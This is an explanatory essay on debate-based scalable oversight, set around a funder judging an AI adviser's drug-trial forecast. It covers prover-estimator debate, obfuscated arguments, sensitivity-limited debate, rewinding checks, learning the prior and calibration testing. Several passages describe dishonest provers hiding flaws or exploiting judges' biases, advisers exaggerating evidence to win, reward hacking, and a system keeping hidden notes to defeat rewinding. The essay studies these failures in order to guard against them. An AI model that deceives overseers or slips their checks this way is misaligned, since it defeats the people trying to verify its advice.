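Let x be a question drawn from some collection, L(x) its right answer, A(x) the prover's answer, and V the prover's total reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one theorem about this reward and another about where training should end up.

The theorem about rewards has two parts. The first part, called completeness, concerns an honest prover. It assumes that on all but a fraction γ of the questions, the prover can correctly answer every sub-claim in its own argument, and that on all but a fraction γ the argument is ρ-stable. Then on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has,

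E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1),

where E stands for the average over the random draws. With ρ at 4 and a depth of 5, the honest prover's guaranteed margin is 1/4⁶, or 1/4096.

The second part, called soundness, covers every prover, including those that use obfuscated arguments. For any prover and any small number η above zero, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's reward, averaged over the questions as well as the draws, down to

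E[V] ≤ P(A(x) = L(x))/ρ^(d+1) + η.

A prover that answers 90% of the questions correctly can therefore expect at most 0.9/4096 plus η, compared with 1/4096 for a prover that is always right and has stable arguments. If η is small enough, the prover does best by telling the truth.

The theorem about training assumes that the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then adapts to it. Economists call a stable outcome of such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium. Suppose that training gets both debaters to within ε/ρ^(d+1) of the best reward they could achieve in this game, and that unanswerable or unstable sub-claims cost an honest prover no more than 2ε/ρ^(d+1) on average. (Here ε is just a small number chosen by the trainers.) Then

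P(A(x) = L(x)) > 1 − 5ε.

If ε is 1%, the prover answers more than 95% of the questions correctly. The trainers can also check whether training worked from the prover's average reward, because a prover that can't find stable arguments it understands will fall short of the honest margin.

These margins are very small. With ρ at 4 and five layers, an ε of 1% requires training to come within about 0.0000025 of the best possible reward, when a single leaf can be worth almost 1. By a rough calculation, if rewards varied by about 0.1 from one debate to the next, the trainers would need about 670,000 debates to distinguish an average reward of 1/4096 from zero. Checking everything may still take more work, since a tree with ten sub-claims per claim and five layers has 100,000 leaves per question. But the protocol saves work only when ρ is well below the number of sub-claims.

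### What the estimator must be able to do

The proof of soundness describes how one might build the estimator. One starts with any probabilities, looks for a pattern that the prover could use to tell them apart from the right answers, adjusts the probabilities to remove it, and repeats. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this process must end after a limited number of corrections. The final probabilities may give very little information about where the flaw is, but the prover can't exploit their remaining errors.

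Nobody could follow this recipe, because each correction uses the right answers to the questions. The proof shows only that a good enough estimator of limited size exists, and training would have to find it from the rewards alone.

The limit on its size is proportional to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question and each use of the prover counts as one operation. The factor 2^(3q) arises because the estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers. It is 4,096 for four sub-claims and about 1.07 billion for ten. The factor 1/η² is also large. To get the 95% accuracy above, η has to be about 1/410,000, which makes 1/η² about 168 billion. These figures are upper limits, and a trained model might well manage with much less. They do favour splitting a claim into only a few sub-claims, though, while stability is easier to achieve with many pieces of evidence.

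The estimator also has to know whatever the prover knows. When a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary asked what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones. A stronger prover could use arguments that the estimator can't handle. A funder with a powerful new adviser therefore shouldn't use last year's model as the estimator.

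Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked about systematic human bias. Suppose people think almost any cheerful claim is probable and almost any gloomy one improbable. The human at the leaf might accept "the drug is safe" but reject "the drug has no serious side effects" because it mentions side effects. Since the prover writes the sub-claims and chooses which to pursue, it could force the estimator to contradict either the human or itself. Irving agreed that this was a big problem and that it affects other forms of debate too.

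Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, list two further weaknesses. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The estimator it guarantees is also suited to one particular prover and may have to change whenever the prover does, which they expect to make training harder. A funder deciding on one trial can't rely on the result of one debate. The theorem concerns what a model would learn over many debates, and the funder would benefit later from using that model.

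The theorems are particularly hard to apply to forecasts because they assume that every sub-claim is either true or false and that an honest prover knows which. The adviser's 62% is partly about patients who haven't enrolled yet, so the funder would have to ask about something that already has an answer, such as whether the published evidence supports a chance of at least 50%. Even then, the adviser might know the right answers to sub-claims about what the papers report, but if it is only 80% sure that the biomarker is valid, the guarantee for honest provers doesn't cover an argument that relies on that sub-claim.

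### The error in the first version

In the 2025 version, the estimator gave each sub-claim a probability conditional on the random draws for earlier sub-claims, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues mistakenly defined stability in terms of these conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects this by using marginal probabilities, the overall probability of each sub-claim regardless of how the others turn out.

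In the hospital example, suppose the random draw for the first hospital comes out as "wrong". Since only one hospital is wrong, the estimator's conditional probability that the second hospital's records are accurate becomes 100%. But the draw gives no information about the real hospitals, so there is still a 25% chance that the second one has the error. A dishonest prover could call the 100% too high and gain 0.25 on average without knowing where the error is, whereas it would gain nothing if the estimator used the marginal probability of 0.75.

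Once the debate uses marginal probabilities, stability has to cover sub-claims that fail together. Take a conclusion that holds if at least two of three studies are sound, and suppose that all three are. If an estimator gives each study an independent 10% chance of being unsound, the conclusion fails only 2.8% of the time. But the estimator could also say that there is a 90% chance that all three are sound and a 10% chance that none is. Each study still has a 90% chance of being sound, yet the conclusion now fails 10% of the time. The old definition ignored this second estimator, because its conditional probabilities are far from the truth. (If the first study is unsound, it is certain that the others are too.)

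The correction makes the result weaker. The first version required arguments in which errors shrink between the sub-claims and the conclusion, so that a ten-point error in the sub-claims moves the conclusion by less than five. Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example of an argument whose conclusion deserves 95% when each sub-claim deserves 90%. Under the new definition, this cannot be guaranteed for any argument whose conclusion depends on its sub-claims, because an estimator can always put the whole 10% on all the sub-claims failing at once. The lowest possible ρ is therefore 1, and for most arguments it is higher, which is why the honest prover's margin gets smaller with every layer. The limit on the estimator's size also rose from a factor of 2^(2q) to 2^(3q), about a thousandfold increase for ten sub-claims.

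### How much the result changes

Barnes was very impressed by the technical work in the 2025 version, but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into parts. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Her original question was how to tell long, delicate honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A judge could always have stayed safe by ignoring all such arguments, and prover-estimator debate does something similar by requiring stability. In her view, it doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano gave in 2020.

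She described two ways debate could still work. First, the problem may be rare in practice, because dishonest debaters have trouble producing such arguments or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. She thought exceptions were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation, but that they might not be common. She also wondered whether the honest debaters in her experiments could have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Second, researchers might find a protocol that shows whether the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there was one. People could then trust some long and delicate arguments, like the proof behind the primality test.

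Irving agreed with Barnes's comment. Jacob Pfau, who works with him on debate at the UK AI Security Institute, was less sure. He asked whether she had already known that only honest provers were at risk. If so, he thought the result should still be news to most people who had heard of the problem. He also asked whether she doubted that the estimator in the proof was efficient enough to matter in practice. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a problem for honest provers.

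The disagreement seems to come mostly from people's prior beliefs. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already written in their summary that the paper "does not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice". This question matters most to the funder, because a protocol that is safe but doesn't reward most good advice about drug trials wouldn't be much use. No theorem can establish how much of that advice rests on stable arguments.

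Pfau suggested a way to test this for one kind of advice. Debaters who can see a textbook proof would argue, before a judge who can't, about whether the proof uses a particular theorem. A result can have several correct proofs, so the debaters would have to argue about which approach is more natural, and Pfau admitted it was unclear what would count as independent evidence for that. The same difficulty applies to much of the funder's case, such as whether a recruitment plan looks realistic.

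### Tests with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play both roles, which they describe as the first full test of the protocol. They used small models from Meta's Llama family, mostly one with a billion parameters. The prover had to defend an answer to a multiple-choice question about a long passage from a reading test called QuALITY. Larger models from OpenAI and Google replaced the human at the leaves. To follow the order in the theorem, Guan and Hou updated the estimator in every round of training and the prover in every fifth.

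Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated, and its accuracy stayed at about 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it barely changed from its starting model. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator answered close to 50% every time, even when it was given the passage.

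Guan and Hou say these results don't refute the protocol, but they argue that the failure was structural and not just a matter of scale. They believe ordinary training may never reach the equilibrium in the theorem. The experiment can't really show this, because with models this small the prover couldn't write sensible sub-claims to begin with, so there was little for training to improve.

The set-up also differed from the protocol in important ways. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on the larger models' verdicts about the sub-claims, whereas the protocol would train it only through the game's rewards. To reflect the stability requirement, they checked each leaf several times and took the majority verdict. This makes each verdict more reliable, but an argument that depends on every leaf remains just as delicate. They also kept the debates short and never measured obfuscation, so the test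 provides almost no evidence on whether the protocol can cope with hidden flaws.

Google DeepMind has trained much stronger models with a simpler kind of debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, 2026) describes an experiment in which one copy of a model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged them. The solver learned to fool the judge much less than it did without a critic. But the critic argued in words, as in older forms of debate, and gave no probabilities for separate steps. The judge also read the whole solution, so the experiment didn't test debate on arguments too long for anyone to check.

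## Rejecting arguments that hang on a few pieces of evidence

Prover-estimator debate protects the funder only on average over many questions, and only if training finds an estimator that suits the prover. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that works for each question separately and needs a much less skilful opponent. The adviser splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If the rival shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, the adviser loses. Otherwise, the rival picks one sub-claim at random to pursue.

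### One round of the debate

Suppose the funder asks whether the drug reduces inflammation. There are 99 relevant studies, and everyone agrees to go by the majority. Before the debate they also fix the number of layers d and a limit ρ on sensitivity.

1. The adviser answers the question yes or no.
2. The adviser splits the claim into sub-claims, such as "study 17 is sound and supports the claim", and marks each one true or false. Under the agreed rule, the marks must lead to the adviser's own answer, or it loses.
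3. The rival calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the marks. If the result is above ρ, the adviser loses.
4. Otherwise, the rival draws one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. The adviser must now defend its mark for that sub-claim, and they go back to step 2.
5. After d rounds of splitting, a human judges the sub-claim that remains. The adviser wins if the human agrees with its mark.

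Suppose the adviser says yes and marks 66 studies as supporting the claim. If the right answer is no, at most 49 studies support it, so at least 17 of the 66 marks are false. An opponent that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false mark, even if it knows nothing about the studies. Under the 2018 rules, the opponent had to know which sub-claim was false.

If the adviser marks only 50 studies as supporting the claim, a single false mark could reverse the majority, and a random draw would have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. With ρ set at 4, the adviser loses immediately.

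### Measuring how well an error can hide

The number calculated in step 3 is called fractional block sensitivity. It is the same ρ that measures stability in prover-estimator debate, and it measures how easily a random check can miss a fatal set of errors.

A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if changing the adviser's marks on exactly those sub-claims would reverse the conclusion. If the adviser marks 66 of 99 studies as supporting, any 17 of those 66 form a sensitive block. Whenever the adviser's answer is wrong, its false marks form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would give the right answer.

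To calculate ρ, give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) and make the total weight as large as possible:

maximise the sum of w(B) over all sensitive blocks B,
with every w(B) ≥ 0, and
for each sub-claim, the weights of the blocks containing it adding up to at most 1.

If a claim requires the records of all four hospitals to be accurate, each hospital is a sensitive block by itself. The blocks don't overlap, so each can have a weight of 1, and ρ is 4. Including larger blocks wouldn't raise ρ, because they would use up the same allowance. When the smallest blocks overlap, as they do under majority rule, they have to share the allowance, so the total is lower.

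This is a linear program, so it has a dual, a second problem with the same answer. The dual gives a weight tᵢ to each sub-claim instead:

minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q,
with every tᵢ ≥ 0, and
for each sensitive block, the weights of its sub-claims adding up to at least 1.

The smallest possible total weight is again ρ, and the rival draws sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the adviser's answer is wrong, the sub-claims the adviser marked incorrectly form a sensitive block. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1, so the rival draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

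Majority rule has a simple solution. If the adviser marks a share s of a large body of studies as supporting the claim, false marks must cover a share s − ½ of all the studies to remove the majority. The rival spreads its checks evenly over the supporting studies, which gives

ρ = s/(s − ½).

This is 2.25 when 90% of the studies support the claim, 4 when two thirds do and 11 when 55% do. It is 50 when 50 out of 99 studies support the claim.

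The evidence may also have unequal weights. Suppose an earlier trial in patients counts for 2, two laboratory studies count for 1 each, and the claim holds if the true items add up to more than 1. The adviser marks all three as true. If both laboratory studies were wrong, the total would still be 2, so the claim can fail only if the trial is wrong. The dual puts a weight of 1 on the trial and 0 on the others, so ρ is 1 and the rival always pursues the trial.

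An argument can therefore depend heavily on one piece of evidence, as long as everyone can see which piece it is. A high ρ means the argument could fail in many separate places.

Other rules may be harder to handle. With 99 sub-claims, there are about 2⁹⁹ possible blocks, far too many for the rival to list, so the parties should probably choose a rule with a known solution.

### What it costs to catch a false claim

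At each layer, a false claim leads to another false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, unless the adviser has already lost by breaking a rule. So after d layers, the adviser loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If ρ is 4 and there are five layers, this lower bound is 1 in 1,024.

One debate is not enough, but the funder can repeat it and reject the claim if the adviser ever loses. The chance that a false claim survives n debates is at most (1,023/1,024)ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 3,070 debates. Each debate needs at most one human answer, so this takes at most about 3,070 answers. By comparison, the full tree has 99⁵ leaves, or about 9.5 billion, if every claim has 99 sub-claims.

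| Studies marked as supporting, at every layer | ρ | Debates for 95% assurance with five layers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.25 | about 170 |
| Two thirds | 4 | about 3,070 |
| 55% | 11 | about 480,000 |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | about 940 million |

The guarantee applies to the funder's own question, no matter how the adviser behaves. An adviser that is right also wins every debate if it can split the claim within the limit and mark every sub-claim correctly. Each side's honest strategy works whatever the other side does, which economists call a dominant strategy. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than it is in prover-estimator debate, but they report no experiments.

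They also assume that the human gives one fixed answer to each question, and that this answer is correct by definition, but real judges make random mistakes. If they wrongly reject 1% of true leaves, an honest adviser will lose about 31 of the 3,070 debates, while a dishonest one is guaranteed to lose only about three. The funder could put each leaf to five judges and go by the majority, though this would not remove errors the judges share. If each judge is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, an honest adviser has only about a 3% chance of losing any of the debates.

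### Why nobody can do much better by asking people questions

Li and colleagues prove that this cost is close to the minimum. Suppose every layer of a tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and no two leaves ask the same question. To reach the right verdict with probability 1 − ε, whatever the human answers turn out to be, the judge and an honest rival together must ask at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

questions. For 95% accuracy with ρ at 4 and five layers, that is 922, compared with 3,070 under the protocol. It applies even if they can see the whole tree and question the adviser as much as they like.

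The proof shows that for any plan with m questions, there is a set of leaves whose answers, if changed, would overturn the top claim, yet the probability that the plan covers at least one of those leaves is at most m/1,024. If it covers none of them, the questions get the same answers whether the claim is true or false.

In the lower bound, human judgement is a black box that people can learn about only by asking it questions. Much stronger methods exist for ordinary computer programs. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a powerful but untrusted system can convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof turns each step of the computation into algebra, so the checker has to know what happens inside every step. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement, since they would need something like the code that produces it.

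Chen and colleagues explored one way to relax the black-box assumption. If the answers came from a low-degree polynomial, a fairly simple algebraic formula, the checker would need to test only one randomly chosen point, even for a delicate argument. But that point usually wouldn't correspond to a question a person could read and answer. People can inspect the code of a model that imitates human judges, but a proof about the model would apply to the judges only to the extent that the model imitates them accurately.

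A rival that knows more might also help. The protocol uses almost none of the rival's knowledge of drugs, and the lower bound assumes that the only way to learn what people would say is to ask them. Li and colleagues leave open whether a rival as capable as the adviser could exploit the adviser's limitations.

### Checking one AI system without an opponent

The rival only does a calculation and a random draw, so the funder might wonder whether it needs an opponent. Chen and colleagues' method doesn't use one. It is for robust procedures, whose conclusions stay the same even if a few answers are wrong.

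In the most efficient version for such procedures, the AI system runs the whole procedure and lists every question and answer. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list and proves that the listed answers lead to its conclusion. The judge then picks questions from the list at random and asks people to answer them. Because of the fingerprint, the system can't change an answer after it learns which questions the judge picked.

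*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fingerprint with a saved copy of the system. Once the system has worked out its answers, the judge saves its state, asks for one answer, restores the saved state and asks for another. The system can't adapt an answer to the judge's other questions because it has no memory of them. This is similar to cross-examining saved copies of a debater, and it fails if the system can keep notes somewhere the judge doesn't reset.

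In a small experiment, a program that recognised handwritten digits stood in for the human. The judge needed about 76 of its answers, even for a procedure that used 67 million. Checking was faster than running the procedure only when the procedure used more than about seven million answers, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. Guan and colleagues built the procedures to be robust, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real review of drug trials would be robust.

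Random checks across a whole tree are also less efficient than the rival's targeted draws. In the five-layer tree, where two thirds of the marks at each layer are "true", about 1.4 million false leaves out of 9.5 billion could overturn the top claim if they were in the right places. The judge would need about 20,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one, compared with 3,070 debates. Many of those checks would go to leaves under sub-claims the adviser had already marked false. The single system must also produce all 9.5 billion answers before any checks, whereas a debater marks only 495 sub-claims in each debate.

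More importantly, the judge must have a description of the whole procedure in advance. A funder who could already write down every step of a good drug assessment would need the adviser mainly to save time. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the tasks that nobody knows how to describe this way. In a debate, the adviser can choose how to split each claim as the argument develops.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who questions one language model and sometimes makes mistakes. The person keeps a score that starts at 1. For each check, they work out an upper limit on the probability that a false claim would pass. If the claim passes, they divide the score by that limit, and if it fails any check, they reject it. They accept the claim when the score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim to at most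 5%.

In the example, a person checks whether a conference schedule meets 100 requirements. Each time, they pick one requirement at random, and they check it correctly 90% of the time. A schedule with one conflict has up to a 99.1% chance of passing each check, so the person needs 332 passes in a row before accepting it. A correct schedule has almost no guaranteed chance of passing that many checks, because the person might make a mistake in any round.

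The schedule has a sensitivity of 100, since every requirement must hold. For a majority claim with two thirds of the studies marked as supporting it, ρ is 4. Robust arguments also help when the checker is unreliable. For the majority claim, a person who gets 99% of checks right would need only 11 passes and would accept a true claim about 90% of the time, provided the model always supplied what the person asked for.

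Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second model generated the questions. On one very hard exam, a verifier accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. This didn't test the theorem, because the verifier generated its own questions and didn't follow the scoring rule, but it suggests that questioning a model without prescribed checks can be useless. Zhang and colleagues also exclude contested judgements from their guarantees, so the funder couldn't use the method to decide whether the trial is the best use of the money.

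### When experts dispute the weights

Li and colleagues assume that all parties agree on the aggregation rule beforehand, and that people can easily check that the rule gives the right answer when every sub-claim is marked correctly. Their example is a claim that we would believe if most correct published papers supported it. Few people would accept such a rule for a claim about a drug without first asking how large the studies were and whether they randomised patients.

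Suppose the earlier trial supports the drug and the two laboratory studies don't. The claim holds if the trial counts double, which makes the total 2, but not if every study counts equally, which makes it 1. Two specialists could therefore agree about all three studies and still reach opposite conclusions. The debate wouldn't help them, because it is only a search for false marks and there are none.

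Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed in this way about how to break down the risk of an AI catastrophe. To agree on a rule before a debate, they would first have had to settle much of that disagreement.

One remedy is to make the weight a sub-claim, such as "the trial deserves to count double". Here ρ rises from 1 to 2, because the conclusion now fails if either the trial or its double weight does. That increase is acceptable, and the debaters can argue about the weight using evidence, such as how often trials and laboratory studies have predicted later results. But they also need an agreed rule for weighing that evidence, and at some point someone has to choose a rule that not everyone accepts.

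The funder could also run the debate once under each set of weights that a serious expert defends. If all three studies support the drug, the claim holds whether or not the trial counts double, and the sensitivity is only 1 or 1.5, so the specialists don't need to settle their dispute. If the verdicts differ, the funder knows that more checking of the studies won't resolve the disagreement and can ask why the trial should count double. I think running the debate several times is the more practical remedy when there are only a few competing sets of weights.

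Agreeing on a rule also leaves open how the evidence is divided into items. Suppose 55 of 100 studies support the claim, so ρ is 11. If the adviser lists each supporting study as two papers, 110 of 155 items support it and ρ falls to 3.4. The case looks sturdier without any new evidence. Counting studies of the same patients separately has a similar effect, as does leaving out unfavourable studies. The theorem assumes that people will spot and reject a bad split, so the funder needs somebody to check the list of studies before the debate begins.

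### Correct arguments that break the limit

Li and colleagues think the limit on sensitivity is natural for fuzzy judgements. They would be very suspicious of an argument that depends on many such judgements all being right. Their view seems reasonable for the inflammation claim, since nobody can assess 99 studies reliably enough for a majority of one to mean much.

Some correct arguments need every part. The trial's chain of five steps, from recruiting patients to reporting on time, has a ρ of 5. If the limit is 4, the adviser can group two steps into one sub-claim and the other three into another, then split each group in the next layer. These splits have sensitivities of 2 or 3, so they are all allowed. The debate saves no work compared with checking all five steps, but five steps are few enough for the funder to check them all.

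Grouping doesn't reduce the work of checking long arguments of this kind. If a conclusion needs 10,000 separate records all to be accurate, the lower bound rules out any reliable shortcut that treats the answers as a black box. The funder would have to check nearly all of them, find a different argument or do without the conclusion. Audits and safety reviews often have this form, because one missed problem can make the conclusion false.

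Close calls also break the limit. If 52% of the evidence favours the trial over another project, ρ is 26. A wrong choice may do little harm when the projects are almost equally good. But studies may also be narrowly split on something serious, such as whether the drug damages the liver. The funder then needs to know that the evidence is nearly balanced, and shouldn't treat a majority of one study as proof of safety.

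The rules discourage an adviser from reporting that the evidence is closely split. Suppose 50 of the 99 studies support the inflammation claim and the adviser reports exactly that. The answer is right, but with a limit of 4 the adviser loses immediately. If it instead marks 66 studies as supporting the claim, 16 of the marks are false, but it still wins a one-layer debate about 76% of the time (50 out of 66).

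As in prover-estimator debate, the guarantee against false answers doesn't depend on stability. But here an adviser with a correct but delicate argument does better by exaggerating its evidence. Repeating the debate reduces the benefit of exaggerating, but the accurate account still never wins. The funder could let the adviser decline to answer when the evidence is too close, and reward this more than losing a debate but less than winning one. The funder would also need to check how often the adviser declined, or the adviser could avoid difficult questions that have robust answers.

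## Judgements whose reasons cannot be set out

Debate protocols need a written case that the adviser can split into sub-claims. Suppose the adviser has instead learned from the records of thousands of earlier drug trials, and its 62% estimate reflects how closely this trial resembles some of them. If the funder asks why the estimate isn't 50%, the adviser can only point to the resemblance.

Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that people know things in broadly two ways, by reasoning step by step, as in logic or arithmetic, and by generalising from data, as a doctor does after seeing the same rash many times. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning, so it misses much of what experts know but can't argue for. An expert's argument may be short because it uses concepts that have served her well for years. Without those concepts, it might become so long that even she couldn't find a mistake in it.

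### Thinking that does not split

People are unaware of most of the steps in their own thinking. Someone who reads "5 × 8" thinks "forty", and a fielder runs to where the ball will land, but neither can observe how their brain worked it out. A strong chess player sees at a glance that a position is promising. The mathematician Ramanujan wrote down formulas that he couldn't prove.

This is a problem for any method that relies on many small questions. Learning to judge a chess position at a glance takes thousands of hours of practice, and nobody can acquire that skill while answering one short sub-question. The method could start with people who are already experts, but it would then be limited to the skills they already had.

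Beliefs may also be hard to separate from wishes. *Human decision processes are not well factored* gives the example of someone who suggests building a tool and has to answer a colleague's practical objections. The suggestion came partly from beliefs about the world and partly from fondness for the idea. The essay argues that people can separate what they believe from what they value, but only with effort and only for the matter at hand. A reviewer who has spent ten years on a disease may also struggle to separate "this drug will probably work" from "I want this drug to work".

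Defenders can reply that the method needs an argument the judge can check, which needn't be the one that convinced the expert. Barnes and Christiano accept that an honest debater may have reached its answer by instinct, but in the debate it would have to justify that instinct or make the case without it. Mathematicians do something similar when they guess a theorem and then look for a proof. Others later proved many of Ramanujan's formulas, and their proofs are valid whether or not they resemble his thinking.

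This reply is weaker for forecasts. A proof settles a theorem no matter where the guess came from, but a substitute argument about the drug may support a different number from the original forecast. Suppose a specialist says 62%, while the published studies and base rates support only 50%. The other 12 points depend on her experience, and the funder has to decide whether to trust it.

### Learning the prior

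Barnes and Christiano mention Christiano's proposal, learning the prior, as one possible way to trust what a model has learned from data. It would turn what is learned from the data into written background beliefs that a person can read and use.

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains a simplified version using photos of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photos is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photos are on grass. An ordinary image model might learn that many white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky". This rule fits the labelled photos as well as a description of a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog does, but it fails for huskies on grass. Before seeing any photos, people would find the description far more plausible than the rule, and the proposal uses that judgement.

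For the drug trial, let xᵢ be a description of past trial i, yᵢ its result, and z a text of background beliefs. The procedure has four steps.

1. People judge how plausible different texts are before seeing the results of the trials. A model learns to imitate these judgements, which are called the prior.
2. People read a text and the description of one past trial, and judge how likely its result was if everything in the text is true. A second model learns to imitate these judgements, which are called the likelihood.
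3. A program searches for the text z that maximises

   log Prior(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

   where the sum covers all the past trials.
4. People use the winning text to predict some of the new trials. A model learns to imitate their predictions and forecasts the remaining trials.

Nobody has to study more than one trial at a time. People would compare two texts or two answers instead of stating logarithms, which makes the judging easier. The models imitate people only on the kinds of cases they learned from. People make the step from old trials to new ones, where an ordinary model might rely on something like the snow.

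Suppose there are ten past trials and two candidate texts. Text A gives a trial an 80% chance of success if the drug helped patients in an earlier randomised study, and 20% otherwise. Text B gives it a 90% chance if the sponsor's head office is near the sea, and 10% otherwise. Text A predicts the right result in eight trials, and text B happens to do so in all ten.

| | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
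| Prior judged by people | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Log prior | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Log likelihood of the ten results | −5.0 | −1.1 |
| Total | −9.6 | −12.6 |

Text B fits the results better, but the prior puts text A ahead by about 3, making it about 19 times as probable as text B. For a new drug that did well in an earlier randomised study and has an inland sponsor, a person would predict 80% using text A and 10% using text B.

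The result depends heavily on the prior. A useless rule that is right half the time has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten results, so a search through a million such rules should find about a thousand that fit perfectly. People have to judge each of those implausible enough to reject. If they gave text B a prior of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, it would win.

People are bad at judging probabilities this small. Supporters of the proposal answer that nobody can offer a better prior than the considered judgement of people with AI help, who could adopt a neural network's own prior if they preferred it. This may be right in principle, but telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000 remains just as hard.

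### When the text is too long to read

Everything a model had learned from thousands of trials might fill a library if it were written down. Two AI systems could debate what to predict about a new trial, assuming that everything in the library is true, and the judge would read little beyond the few relevant passages they quoted. If the library were too long to write down, another model could produce passages on request, breaking each broad claim into simpler ones until a person could read them directly. This is another form of layered justification, and it raises the same worries about flaws that nobody can find.

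Barnes also considers replacing much of the text with a neural network whose parts have written labels, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". Even a blind person could then classify a photo using the detectors for ears, tail and fluffy coat, instead of following written instructions to calculate the answer pixel by pixel. But the labels might be wrong. A snow detector labelled "husky" would do just as well on the labelled photos, so people would have to notice that it responds even when there is no sign of ears, tail or coat.

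Some knowledge may not fit into words or labels. Barnes points out that showing somebody examples of a dog breed is probably much easier than describing it, and that writing instructions about how proteins fold would be harder still. Searching for a good text is also difficult, because a program can calculate which small changes would improve a neural network but can't do the same for a long text. A person who has read excellent notes may still forecast worse than one who has practised on the cases for years. The specialist's extra 12 points could come from knowledge that is missing from the notes.

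Barnes called the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm. A later overview, *Notes on Learning the Prior*, treats it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan, and explains difficulties that Irving raised in 2022. People on AI safety forums were still linking to Barnes's post in June 2026, in one case while discussing prompt optimisation, in which a program searches for the written instructions that make a model perform best. Prompt optimisation resembles step 3, but a model rather than a person reads the text, and the search doesn't normally reward instructions for being plausible to people.

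### Testing the judgement like an instrument

A nurse can trust a thermometer without knowing how it works if somebody has tested it against known temperatures. The funder can test the adviser the same way, by asking it to forecast many other trials and comparing its forecasts with the results. If about 60% of the trials it gave a 60% chance succeed, the funder has a reason to trust its 62%. The record can then go into the tree as a leaf that the judge can check. If the forecasts are consistently off, so that 70% forecasts come true 60% of the time, the funder can read "70%" as 60%.

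A useful record has to be long. Suppose the adviser says 70% each time but the true rate is 60%. After 20 trials, the funder should expect 12 successes instead of 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. The usual standard is a test that wrongly accuses a good forecaster 5% of the time (5% significance) and catches the bad one 80% of the time (80% power). The number of forecasts it needs is roughly

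n = ((1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.7 − 0.6))² ≈ 170.

With 170 forecasts, the funder should expect 119 successes from a good forecaster and 102 from a bad one, and would treat 107 or fewer as a warning sign. Telling the two apart takes many more forecasts when the gap between them is smaller or the events are rarer.

| Stated probability | True rate | Resolved forecasts needed |
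|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | about 170 |
| 70% | 65% | about 680 |
| 1% | 2% | about 980 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 9,900 |

Each number in the table is how many forecasts are needed at one stated probability. An adviser that spreads its forecasts evenly over ten probability levels would need 1,700 for the test in the first row to work at each level. The formula assumes that the results are independent. If the trials come in groups of ten that test similar drugs, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the number needed at each level rises from 170 to about 480.

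A funder that pays for five trials a year would wait 34 years for 170 results. The adviser could also forecast other organisations' trials, or old trials using only information that was available at the time. AI forecasting companies already test their systems on past events, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). They give a system a snapshot of past data, see how it would have forecast a known event, then change its instructions and run it again. This is a fair test only if the results weren't in the system's training data. A company that keeps adjusting its system to the same questions also needs new questions for the final test.

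If 55% of phase 3 trials succeed, an adviser that gives every trial a 55% chance will be perfectly calibrated but won't help a funder choose between them. The funder therefore needs a proper score as well as a calibration record, because a proper score rewards forecasts that separate the successes from the failures.

### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

By late 2026, AI systems had built up records of this kind on public questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In its earlier *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the institute had found superforecasters clearly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and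 had projected that the best models would catch up in late 2026.

The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, writes sub-questions, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and gives the final forecast. Cassi AI's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. These questions often need judgement about one-off events.

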